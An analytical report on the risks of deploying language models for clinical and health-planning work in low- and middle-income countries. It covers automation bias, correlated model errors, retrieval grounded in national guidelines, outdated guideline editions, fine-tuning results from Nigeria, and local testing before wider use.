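*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated test with 223 health professionals that provides better evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support lowered their accuracy below its starting level.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The inexperienced readers' score fell so far that the wrong suggestions probably misled them, as well as failing to help them.

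Medical experience seems to partly protect people from AI errors. A study of nearly 800 people, reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, tested an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the tool was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If both changes are measured from the same baseline, such a tool helps laypeople on average only when it is right more than about 62% of the time. Primary care physicians were not swayed by the wrong advice, and medical students deferred to the tool more than physicians did. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the tool's answer before forming their own.

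In LMICs, the person who has to catch a language model's error is often a community health worker or a patient. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reviews research with India's village health workers, who are called accredited social health activists. In a study from before language models became common, many of these workers treated an AI's output as infallible. In a later study, presenting a chatbot's advice as a story led them to rely on it uncritically in ambiguous cases. These studies don't show that they defer to AI more than people with similar training in a rich country would.

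Scarce checking may itself increase automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The task was labelling data, not medicine, but checking surely takes more effort in a clinic where the guideline is in another building. If the same effect occurs there, scarcity lets more errors through both by removing the means to check and by making people less inclined to try.

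Some evidence, however, suggests that physicians do not copy a chatbot's advice wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which software could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Physicians may still have copied a few errors, since these would barely change the overall pattern. In Nairobi, the more common problem with red alerts was that officers ignored sound advice, although with an earlier version of the tool they kept more than half of the harmful advice in their notes.

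### No guideline in the building

A nurse who doubts a language model's answer needs something to check it against. Banigbe, Halim and colleagues (2026), in *Service availability and readiness for diabetes and hypertension care among health facilities*, surveyed 84 facilities in Lagos State, Nigeria, in late 2020. Of the 78 that diagnosed or treated diabetes, only 11 had any guideline for it, and none had a paper copy of a national one. Staff at 97% of them looked up other countries' guidelines online.

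Those facilities were probably better equipped than most, since nine in ten were in urban areas and all had passed a state inspection. Nigeria also reported having no approved national guidelines for the main non-communicable diseases between 2017 and 2022, so nobody could have checked a model's answer about diabetes against one. Cornick, Picken and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing health information inequities* that many LMICs lack the resources to adapt guidance to their own conditions.

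Health workers cannot always open a guideline that has been put online. *Challenges in the delivery of health services for people living with HIV* reports that, according to staff at HIV clinics in Dar es Salaam, the Tanzanian ministry had stopped sending printed guidelines because they were on its website, which not every office could open. *Information Seeking Practices and Availability of Smart Devices Among Healthcare Professionals*, a survey in Pakistan, found that 71% of respondents had a clinical question at least once a day and 26% had no internet at work. Basic phones were the most common device in that survey, so internet access has probably improved since.

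Lack of an internet connection only partly explains why errors go uncaught, because most language models need a connection too. A health worker who can reach ChatGPT can usually reach the health ministry's website. The exception is a small model running offline on a clinic's laptop, which can still be used when online guidelines are unavailable. Users of online models are more likely to leave an answer unchecked because they lack time, because no guideline exists, or because the guideline is a 300-page PDF that is hard to read on a small screen.

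A health worker who runs a clinic alone has no senior nurse at the next desk who can say, without looking it up, that a dose seems high. Working alone therefore plausibly lets more of a model's errors through, but no study reviewed here compares how many of these errors health workers catch alone and with colleagues.

### When the second opinion is another model

Clinic staff with no senior colleague to consult may ask a second chatbot instead. The invented example assumed that this second model repeats half of the uncaught errors, which looks reasonable given real tests. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If the second model is also wrong on 80% of the questions the first got wrong, it would repeat 48% of the first one's errors. The 80% is a guess, and the true figure must vary a good deal with the subject.

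Choosing a very different second model helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. It measured how similar two models were by how far a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. The most different pairs thus had about half as much correlated failure on average, but they still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

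*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures exaggerate the problem for health questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even those with nothing in common.

The most relevant medical test is in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that users can run on their own machines. It also combined models in groups of three and took the majority answer. On about 6% of questions, all three models chose the same wrong option, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. Asking one model repeatedly was also a weak safeguard, because its answers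 were almost as consistent when they were dangerously wrong (88 on a scale of 100) as when they were right (95).

A person is probably a better second check than another model. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. But people and models can make mistakes on the same cases, because some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. If an audit finds that both are wrong on 1.5%, the model is catching fewer of the clinicians' mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

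The order of the two opinions also matters. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. This was a later analysis of just 58 cases, but the difference is large. A health worker who types "I think this is malaria, do you agree?" makes it more likely that the model will repeat that diagnosis.

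One trial does suggest that other models can be a useful check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

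The design made the task easier for the three checking models, though, because the errors were deliberate and there was no particular reason for the models to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake because its training text was out of date, the other models may well have learned from the same text and show a green light.

### One model in many clinics

When one model serves a whole country, its errors reach many patients at once. Suppose 200 clinics each treat ten patients a year to whom a certain rule applies. If each clinic separately has a 5% chance of getting the rule wrong, about ten clinics will get it wrong and about 100 patients a year will get the wrong treatment. If all 200 clinics follow one model with a 5% chance of getting the rule wrong, there is a 95% chance that no patients get the wrong treatment and a 5% chance that all 2,000 do.

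The average is 100 patients either way, so sharing a model does not by itself increase expected harm, but it does make an error harder to notice. If only ten clinics make the mistake, a district officer might wonder why they order so much more quinine than the others, whereas no clinic stands out if all 200 make it. On the other hand, the developer of a shared model can correct it everywhere in a day, while retraining the staff of ten clinics could take months.

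Nobody seems to have documented a national failure of this kind in health care, and the closest evidence comes from a simulation of hiring. Kim and colleagues had up to 20 employers use language models to rank job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Patients who seek a second opinion at another clinic could be in a similar position if both clinics consult similar models. The comparison is loose because some applicants were unsuited to the job, and any competent employer would have rejected them.

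Patients with certain conditions may fare badly whichever model their clinic uses. In the radiology test, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient on each of the 15 most dangerous questions, and on one question 33 did. Those 15 questions, under a tenth of the total, accounted for at least a third of all such answers. Wind and colleagues tested models on text questions from one specialty, so the proportions will differ elsewhere, but a ministry that looks only at average accuracy could easily miss such a pattern.

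### Mistakes that take years to notice

Some checks catch an error before anyone acts on it. Others come later, when someone notices that patients are doing badly, and these limit how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one health system corrects a model's mistake after a month and another after a year. In the second system, staff will have asked the faulty model twelve times as many questions before the correction. Combined with the sixfold difference in uncaught errors, this makes the harm 72 times as great, because the two disadvantages multiply.

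The malaria rule that changed in 2022 shows why a model's errors are hard to notice. Suppose a clinic treats ten women a year for malaria in early pregnancy and follows a model that still recommends quinine. If the choice of drug explains the whole difference in outcomes between quinine and the treatment now recommended, the clinic will see one additional miscarriage, stillbirth or serious birth defect about every two years. Miscarriage is common, so even an attentive midwife would have no reason to suspect the model. Only records that link treatments to outcomes across many clinics could reveal the pattern, and most African countries lack adequate records even of deaths.

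Deliberate audits also need many cases. Amoei and colleagues point out that if serious harm follows 1% of cases, experts have to review about 1,000 to expect ten examples. Finding out whether a model and the clinicians using it fail on the same patients takes far more. With the error rates in their worked example and a threshold of 1.2 times the overlap expected by chance, a model and clinicians whose errors were independent would pass the audit only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need about four years to reach 20,000 cases, and experts would have to determine the correct diagnosis for each one.

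Supervisors could notice problems sooner, but many clinics rarely see one. *Organisational and management factors and related end-users' perspectives* found that 83% of the health facilities surveyed in Tanzania had received a supervisory visit in the previous three months, compared with 64% in Uganda, 42% in Ethiopia and none in the Central African Republic. Another Tanzanian study, *Data utilisation and factors influencing the performance of the health management information*, found that only 42% had received such a visit from the district office, so these percentages depend heavily on which facilities the researchers visited.

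A supervisor's visit may not reveal much about treatment. In *Human resource and governance challenges in the delivery of primary eye care*, a study of Nigerian primary care, 85% of staff said supervisors checked data, but only 40% said supervisors watched a patient being treated. Checking that the malaria register is complete will not show a supervisor that a chatbot chose the drug.

Software can store every question and answer, which makes a model's errors easier to trace than a clinician's outdated habits. Penda's records of each alert, for example, let researchers reconstruct what the tool had advised before a patient died. Such records speed up detection only if somebody reads them, and a clinic can't see them when a health worker uses a free chatbot on a personal phone.

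### From a model's answer to the official record

An official record is a good check on a model only if the record doesn't itself depend on a model. The planner in the earlier example took a district's population from a model and reported 90% measles coverage when the true figure was 72%. If the ministry prints the 90% in its annual report, a chatbot that another planner asks about the district a year later could find the report online and answer 90%. If that planner then checks the ministry's table, it will also show 90%, which makes the error more convincing. Only a source with separate origins, such as a household survey, could expose it.

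This cycle is inferred, since nobody appears to have traced a false health figure all the way through it. The first step does happen, as the withdrawal of South Africa's draft policy showed. The clearest evidence of unverified text reaching a finished record comes from the courts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that judges and lawyers in several countries have pasted models' text into decisions and briefs without verifying it, including references to laws that do not exist. Later cases can cite those decisions. In Colombia, roughly one in three of the 3,152 court employees in an official survey had used AI systems.

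The Colombian test also shows that a quick look at the references would miss most of the errors. In one part of the test, fifteen models without web access made 5,140 references to numbered laws and rulings. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist. An official who checked only that each law existed would catch about one bad reference in 30. Accuracy varied widely by model, from 23% for the weakest to 90% for the best.

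Across more than 11,000 written answers, how closely an answer addressed the question had almost no relationship to whether it was correct, so an answer that read well could not be assumed to be accurate. A ministry editor who polishes a model's draft may be improving its readability, which needs the least work.

### When a model still lowers the total

One objection is that weak health systems already make many errors that nobody catches, so a model could add errors of its own and still leave fewer in total. In *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,212 observed visits by sick children in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria between 2013 and 2015. Health workers gave suitable treatment to 76% of the children they diagnosed with malaria, 74% of those with pneumonia or another serious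 chest infection, and 51% of those with dehydration. These figures assume the diagnosis was correct, so the true error rate was probably higher.

Whether a model reduces clinicians' errors overall depends on how many it removes and how many it introduces. In an invented example, a model offers a correction for 60% of clinicians' mistakes, and clinicians accept a third of those corrections. It also gives harmful advice in 10% of the cases that clinicians had right, and they accept half of that advice.

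| Per 100 patients | Weak clinic | Strong clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the model | 40 | 5 |
| Errors the model removes | 8 | 1 |
| Errors the model introduces | 3 | about 5 |
| Errors with the model | 35 | about 9 |

With these numbers, the same model reduces errors in the weak clinic and adds them in the strong one. It reduces errors wherever clinicians get more than 20% of cases wrong without it. Scarce checking increases the model's net effect, whether that is a benefit or a harm. If later checks catch 40% of all errors in the weak clinic, three fewer errors reach patients for every 100 seen. If checks catch 90% in the strong clinic, the model's four added errors per 100 patients fall to less than half an error.

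The objection therefore holds when clinicians often make mistakes, the model is accurate on the subject, and clinicians take enough of its good advice to outweigh the bad. The Pakistani companion trial suggests that these conditions can hold for diagnosing written cases. In that trial, trained physicians with a model scored 29 points higher than those without one.

This argument holds less well when mistakes have little to do with knowledge. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues found that gaps in knowledge explained at most 40% of the failures to treat correctly, and none of them for pneumonia in Burundi. The rest came from health workers who knew the right treatment but did not give it, perhaps because of workload, motivation or missing drugs. An on-screen prompt might remind a hurried nurse of the right treatment, but it cannot supply missing drugs. If the model in the example could correct only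 30% of mistakes instead of 60%, clinicians would have to be wrong in a third of cases before it did more good than harm.

The argument that a language model could reduce errors mostly fails for a planner who wants a national statistic. Even the strongest models got most Nigerian figures wrong when answering from memory, though the correct figures were in published tables. A model would reduce errors only if the planner otherwise had no figure or a very bad guess.

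## Tying answers to national guidelines and records

A planner who needs a national statistic can guard against errors by giving the model the published table. Retrieval does this automatically. When a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents and passes the most relevant extracts to the model along with the question. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of good answers.

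Retrieval can work very well. GPT-4's answers on hepatitis B improved greatly after researchers attached WHO's new guidelines, but the researchers had picked the document themselves. To get the same result in every clinic, a ministry needs a system that finds the right page of the right edition, and most of the steps involved are harder in low- and middle-income countries.

### Collecting, dating and splitting the documents

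Before a language model can draw on national guidelines, someone has to collect them as text. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a retrieval system for the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises England's health service. NICE publishes them in a form that software can download directly. A ministry in an LMIC may have only a scan, and software that converts scans to text can lose the decimal point in a dose. Some guidelines have no digital copy, or none that outsiders can get.

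The documents may also be in the wrong language. *AFP assistant* (Biru, Gemechu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for Ethiopian communities that answers questions about polio and helps people report sudden paralysis in children. Most of the available material was in English, so the team had it translated into Amharic and Afaan Oromo, and native speakers and local medical professionals checked the terms. Only about 19% of the material in those two languages came from local sources, such as health ministry flyers and interviews.

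Each document then needs a label stating its date, the region and type of clinic it covers, and whether it is in force. The software needs these labels to select the passages that apply to the person asking. The date alone is not enough, because WHO's newest advice may include a drug that the country has not yet adopted. In a federal country, a state may have its own rule on who can dispense antibiotics. A hospital protocol may include an injection that a village health post doesn't stock.

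Next, the software splits each document into short passages. A careless split can separate a dose table from its heading, or a recommendation from the sentence that excludes pregnant women. However, short extracts seem to help the model. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on patient scenarios built from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The models followed the guidance more closely when given condensed excerpts than when given the full text on a disease. AI Consult, the tool in Nairobi, similarly has a summary of the relevant Kenyan guidelines in its standing instructions.

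### Finding the right passage

The system uses an embedding model, like the one in the Bangladesh study, to find the stored passages closest in meaning to the question.

Tying a model's answers to retrieved documents often goes wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each step of the process for 200 questions, half from patients and half modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The software retrieved 16 passages per question, of which only three or four were relevant on average. Together, the 16 passages covered a third of the points that a correct answer needed. Fewer than half of the passages the models then used were relevant. GPT-4o's answers were up to 6% less accurate with the documents than without them.

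Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before searching raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, by 12% on one set of exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4%.

The team searched an enormous collection that included medical journals, textbooks and Wikipedia. A ministry's collection of thirty guidelines contains far fewer irrelevant passages, so retrieval should work better there. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* partly supports this. It tested models on a German guideline for oral surgery, and retrieval cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models, which is encouraging for clinics that need a small model running offline. However, another model graded the answers, and the test used only one guideline, so it didn't measure whether a system could find the right one.

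Choosing the right guideline is difficult in primary care. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that locating the right guidance was harder when a patient's symptoms did not point to a particular disease. A clinical officer who types "fever and vomiting for two days" may get the malaria guideline for a child who has meningitis.

### Questions in African languages

The search is even harder when the question is in Hausa or Yorùbá. In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) measured the drop in performance using 93 health articles from WHO's website and 848 claims about them. Human translators put the articles and claims into ten African languages, so the search task was the same in each language.

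The team first had embedding models find the right article for each claim. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant articles appear nearer the top of the results. When claims and articles were in the same language, the best embedding model scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages, ranging from 0.31 in Yorùbá to 0.52 in Swahili.

The gap between English and the African languages was wider when the software had to find the right sentences within an article. The top three sentences it returned contained about 82% of the evidence needed to judge a claim in English, but an average of 46% in the African languages, even with the best embedding model. Much larger embedding models did little better than small ones, and keyword search came close to the best of them, so a ministry would gain little by paying for a bigger search model.

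Some of this gap may come from how the team built the test. People wrote the claims in English while reading the English articles, so they probably reused the articles' words. Translators working separately on a claim and an article may have chosen different words for the same thing, which would make the match harder to find.

Many health workers would ask in their own language when the only guideline is in English or French. In a test that mixed articles in all 11 languages and counted every version of the right article as relevant, the embedding models' average scores for African-language claims fell by half to three quarters. The models tended to rank irrelevant articles in the language of the claim above relevant ones in other languages. A store with only English documents would have no irrelevant articles in the claim's language, so the loss there could be smaller.

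Strong models perform much better once they have the right article. When GPT-5.2 had to classify an article as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, it was right 88% of the time in English and 83% on average in the African languages, with a low of 77% in Wolof. Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was right 80% of the time in English but only 61% in the African languages. Pointing GPT-5.2 to the exact sentences made it slightly less accurate, perhaps because it then used less of the rest of the article.

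With a strong model, search is the weaker part of the system, and one possible remedy is translating the question into English before searching. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which models checked claims in other languages better when researchers translated them into English. But a mistranslated symptom would lead the search to the wrong page.

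The Ethiopian team stored checked translations, the option that takes more resources. On the team's own test, the chatbot scored slightly higher in English (0.92) than in Amharic (0.89) or Afaan Oromo (0.87). But it sometimes retrieved nothing for very short Amharic questions, and it sometimes replied to Amharic in English. The paper's headline accuracy of 0.90 measures how often the model correctly predicted the next piece of text during training, so it is not a rate of correct answers.

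### Citing a page and declining to answer

The system then gives the model the extracts and instructs it to answer only from them and to cite the page. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a system built on NICE guidelines achieved 99.5% faithfulness, meaning that the extracts supported almost everything in its answers, and cut unsafe responses by 67%. However, faithfulness measures only agreement with the extracts, so a system that accurately repeated a withdrawn guideline would score just as well.

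When no passage fits the question, the system should decline to answer. This is fairly easy when the question is off topic. The Ethiopian chatbot, for example, refuses questions unrelated to polio. Declining is harder when the store has passages on the topic but none from the right country.

AMR-Policy GPT, the tool for policies on drug-resistant infections, illustrates the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues, who describe the tool in *Using Large Language Models to Assist Antimicrobial Resistance Policy Development* (2025), built it on documents in several languages from 146 countries, and its answers include references that users can trace. The WHO has 194 member states, all of which have committed to writing a national plan on drug resistance, so at least 48 of them have no documents in the tool. David Graham, one of the developers, said in Gavi's *AI chatbot deployed to target drug resistance*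 that someone in a country with hardly any information of its own can still ask a question, and the tool will look for material related to the question and the place.

A neighbouring country's policy may be the most useful material available to an official drafting a plan, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether pharmacists in their own country may sell an antibiotic without a prescription. The tool is better suited to helping the official. Durham University's *Harnessing AI to respond to the global threat of antimicrobial resistance* (2025) describes it as an information source to assist policymakers and says it is not designed to write full national plans. Chen and colleagues report that they validated its answers by hand, but they still call it a prototype that needs a deeper database and more testing.

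### Whether documents close the gap between North and South

Coelho and colleagues tested whether giving models documents makes them equally accurate about different parts of the world. They collected 600 short statements from news articles, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 labeled each statement true, false or unclear, first without documents, then with access to Wikipedia, and then with the article containing the answer. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, with Africa, Latin America and the Middle East grouped as the Global South.

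| What the model had | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement only | 85.2% | 69.4% | 15.8 |
| Access to Wikipedia | 64.5% | 43.1% | 21.4 |
| The right article | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.4 |

Giving the model the right article nearly closed the gap, while Wikipedia widened it, though both results need some qualification. For the false statements, the article was a professional fact-check, so the model mostly had to read a journalist's verdict, whereas a clinical guideline seldom settles a case so directly.

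The Wikipedia result looks worse than it is, because the test counted "unclear" as wrong. GPT-4o gave that answer to 184 statements from memory and to 396 with Wikipedia. Its definite mistakes, where it called a true statement false or a false one true, fell from 26 to 7. An "unclear" answer leaves a nurse no worse off than before she asked, but a definite mistake could harm a patient. Llama 3.3 was less cautious and made 95 definite mistakes with Wikipedia, compared with 100 without it.

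These were 2024 models judging general news, but more recent tests on medicine by Bergamaschi and colleagues had similar results. Web search raised Gemini's adherence to recently updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points and to the reference work's international editions by 4.2 points. Adherence was still much lower than when the model was given the right guideline. Those international editions draw heavily on British, European and other major guidelines, so web search may help even less with a guideline from Niger.

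A ministry therefore has good reason to build its own store of guidelines instead of relying on a chatbot that searches the web. The benefit depends on the store holding the right edition of each guideline.

### One question and two editions

In this invented example, a ministry published malaria guidelines in 2019 and again in 2024, when it adopted WHO's new rule for early pregnancy. A clinical officer asks which drug to give a woman who is eight weeks pregnant and has malaria without signs of severe illness. The same software and model answer the question twice, using a different document store each time.

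| | Store with the 2024 edition | Store with only the 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Passage found | Page 38, malaria in early pregnancy | Page 41, malaria in early pregnancy |
| Answer | Artemether-lumefantrine, twice a day for three days | Quinine, every eight hours for seven days |
| Does the cited page exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the page support the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the country's current treatment? | Yes | No |

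If the store holds the old edition, the woman gets the wrong drug even though every step works as designed. A careful officer who opens page 41 will find the recommendation for quinine there and may then trust the answer more. Software that compares the answer with the passage would also find that they match. The officer would have reason to doubt the answer only if they saw the edition's date and knew that a newer edition exists.

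If the 2024 edition were added and the old one kept, the search would probably rank their passages about equally, because both are about malaria in early pregnancy. The model would then receive two contradictory recommendations. The software should search only passages labelled as in force. The ministry has to supply that label, because page 41 would still be the official guidance in a country that had not yet adopted the new rule.

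Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026), in *SentryLine*, built a system with such version checks for 57 American guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. These guidelines can change a great deal. For example, a 2019 update changed the 2016 advice on which breast cancer patients should have chemotherapy. When the software adds a document to its store, it looks for wording that announces an update. After the model writes an answer, a separate check searches the retrieved passages for a newer recommendation, and it must quote the newer text to flag the answer as outdated.

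The results are mixed on the questions that matter most here, which mention both an outdated standard and the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system with version checks answered 59% of them fully correctly, compared with 44% to 51% for three ordinary retrieval systems, but Gemini without any documents reached 57%. With DeepSeek-R1, all three ordinary systems did better than the one with version checks. The system with version checks had a large lead on questions that required several steps of reasoning, but it also searches documents differently from the others, so the version checks may not be the reason for that lead.

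In the example, these checks would not have helped the officer with the old store, because it contained no newer passage to quote. A cheaper safeguard would be for the ministry to maintain a public list of the editions in force, which the software would check before every answer. If page 41 came from an edition not on the list, the software would warn the officer.

### Fine-tuning two models in Nigeria

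Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the model can answer without looking anything up. This suits a clinic with a poor internet connection, and it can teach the model local care practices. But the model then has no page to cite, and the developer has to retrain it when a guideline changes.

HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs health chatbots on WhatsApp, tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tuned one version for maternal health and another for vaccination. On each subject, they asked the original model and the tuned version the same 100 questions. Two Nigerian physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, and flagged serious problems.

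| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal health, average rating | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| Maternal health, serious problems flagged | 14 | 7 |
| Vaccination, average rating | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Vaccination, serious problems flagged | 13 | 38 |

Fine-tuning made the maternal model slightly better and the vaccination model worse. Problems halved in maternal health, which could easily be chance with numbers this small, but they tripled in vaccination, which is hard to attribute to chance. Safety concerns about vaccination answers rose from 3 to 15, and about two thirds of those involved bad advice on keeping vaccines cold. One physician noted that the tuned model underestimated how long a mixed vaccine can be used during a power cut.

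The training data probably explains much of the difference. The maternal model was trained on more than 36,000 questions and answers, about a third of them prepared by clinicians. The vaccination model was trained on about 9,000. GPT-4o wrote 89% of those from web pages, and none came from clinicians. Because the two sets differed in both size and origin, the test cannot show which mattered more.

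The physicians' overall preference scores for the vaccination answers were almost identical, at 4.16 for the tuned model and 4.14 for the original, even though serious problems had risen threefold. An organisation that asked its staff only which chatbot they preferred would therefore have had no reason to reject the worse one.

The two physicians both work for HelpMum and co-wrote the paper, although Ajibade and colleagues call them independent. Blinding reduces the risk of favouritism, and the poor vaccination result suggests that the physicians did not simply favour HelpMum's models. Other models wrote the 200 questions, so the questions may be clearer than those a worried mother would type. The test also did not include Llama with retrieval, so it cannot show which safeguard works better.

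Retrieval still looks better than fine-tuning for national rules and figures, because an editor can replace a page in minutes and a user can check it. Developers can also combine the two. The Ethiopian team fine-tuned its model on 468 questions and answers and also had it retrieve passages, but did not report how much each method contributed.

### Errors that a correct document cannot fix

Grounding, or tying answers to documents, works best against gaps in the model's memory. A model that never learned Nigeria's stunting rate can read it from the survey report, and if every citation has to match a stored page, the model cannot cite a paper that does not exist. If the stored documents are current, grounding also keeps most of the outdated advice from the model's training out of its answers.

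Reading errors remain, since even the best models sometimes leave out part of a change when they are given the new guidance. The user can also ask the wrong question. If a nurse asks for the dose of a drug that a child should not have, the system may find and correctly cite the dose table for that drug.

Grounding also passes on any mistake in the record. If the vaccine planner's wrong population figure came from an old census, a retrieval system could find the same figure in the statistics office's table and cite the page. The order would still be too small, and the planner would have less reason to check the figure against the clinics' tallies.

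Most of the remaining work is preparing and updating the documents. *MDIA* estimates that connecting an existing medical system to a prepared store of guidelines would take two or three days. Preparing the store takes much longer, and someone at the ministry has to update it every time a guideline changes.

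## Testing, human review, reporting and rules before wide use

Besides keeping guidelines up to date, a ministry has to decide which questions a model may answer, who checks the answers, and what staff should do when an answer harms a patient. WHO's fullest advice on these decisions is its guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in images or sound as well as text. WHO released it in January 2024, though its website now lists it under 25 March 2025.

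The main safeguards appear below in roughly the order a ministry would come to them. Each one affects a different part of the harm calculation or how long an error lasts. The costs are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Who does it | Main cost | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a model | Ministry staff and future users | A few days of meetings | Questions put to an unsuitable model |
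| Local testing | Clinicians, perhaps with a university | Weeks of clinicians' time | Error rate |
| Human review | A named person in each clinic or office | Staff time every day | Errors that nobody catches |
| Staged release | A few clinics, with researchers | Delay and patient follow-up | Patients exposed before a fault appears |
| Incident reporting | Health workers and a regulator | Investigators' salaries | Time until someone corrects an error |
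| Retesting or withdrawal | Ministry and supplier | Repeat tests and a fallback | New errors after an update |

### Deciding whether to use a model

WHO warns that if a ministry in a low-income country asks a model to summarise the treatment of a disease, the model might reproduce an approach that suits only a high-income country, as AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be ‘dangerous’* reports. Suppose the ministry asks how to organise stroke care, and the model recommends an immediate brain scan followed by a clot-dissolving drug for suitable patients. The advice could be accurate and its references real, but if the country has three scanners, all in the capital, it is useless for most patients. Checking the facts would not reveal this, so someone also has to ask whether a district hospital could follow the advice.

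In its 2026 discussion paper on policy-making, WHO suggests that officials score how mature a tool is, assess its likely effects on society and run a pilot before adopting it. WHO also states in its 2024 guidance that a model should not displace health spending that would do more good. A ministry could, for instance, compare the cost of a chatbot with that of printing the malaria guideline for every clinic.

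In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) list risks that could structure this discussion. They held focus groups about vaccines, opioid addiction and violence between partners with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. They then sorted the participants' concerns into four categories and wrote example questions for each.

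The four groups are easiest to see in an invented case, a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines:

- **Individuals:** a parent gets the wrong date for the next dose.
- **Human-centred care:** parents stop asking the nurse, who might have noticed that a child was underweight.
- **Information ecosystems:** wrong answers spread through WhatsApp groups, and parents come to distrust correct advice too.
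- **Technology accountability:** nobody knows whether the ministry or the supplier has to correct an error.

The participants were in the United States, so they may not have thought of problems such as a missing national guideline or a language that the model handles badly. The list also records people's concerns and is not evidence that discussing them prevents harm. Still, one public health director in the study said they "wouldn't feel like I know enough to ask the right questions". A ready-made list should help with that, and it costs almost nothing to use.

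Staff can still use a language model if their health ministry decides not to buy one. Moëll and Sand Aronsson, in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that a ban would probably lead people to use models in secret, where no institution could make that use safer. They offer this opinion without data, but it is plausible because anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot. A ministry that buys no model should still tell its staff which uses are most dangerous, such as asking for a child's drug dose.

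### Testing on local questions

A local test starts with real questions from clinics and district offices, in the languages people use there. Clinicians use the current national guideline to write a reference answer to each question, then mark the model's answers.

Testing mostly takes clinicians' time. If a reference answer takes 10 minutes to write and two clinicians each spend 5 minutes marking the model's reply, a test of 400 questions would take about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's work. Testing a second model on the same questions would add 67 hours. The markers should record whether an answer is wrong, out of date, incomplete or dangerous, and whether a local clinic could carry out its advice.

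Such tests can find faults that general tests miss. The Rwandan study found Meditron-70B's answers in Kinyarwanda unusable. A ministry that had tested the model only in English could have bought it without discovering this.

A test of this size cannot rule out rare dangerous answers. If the clinicians find none among 400, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a service that answers 100,000 questions a year would give about 750 dangerous answers.

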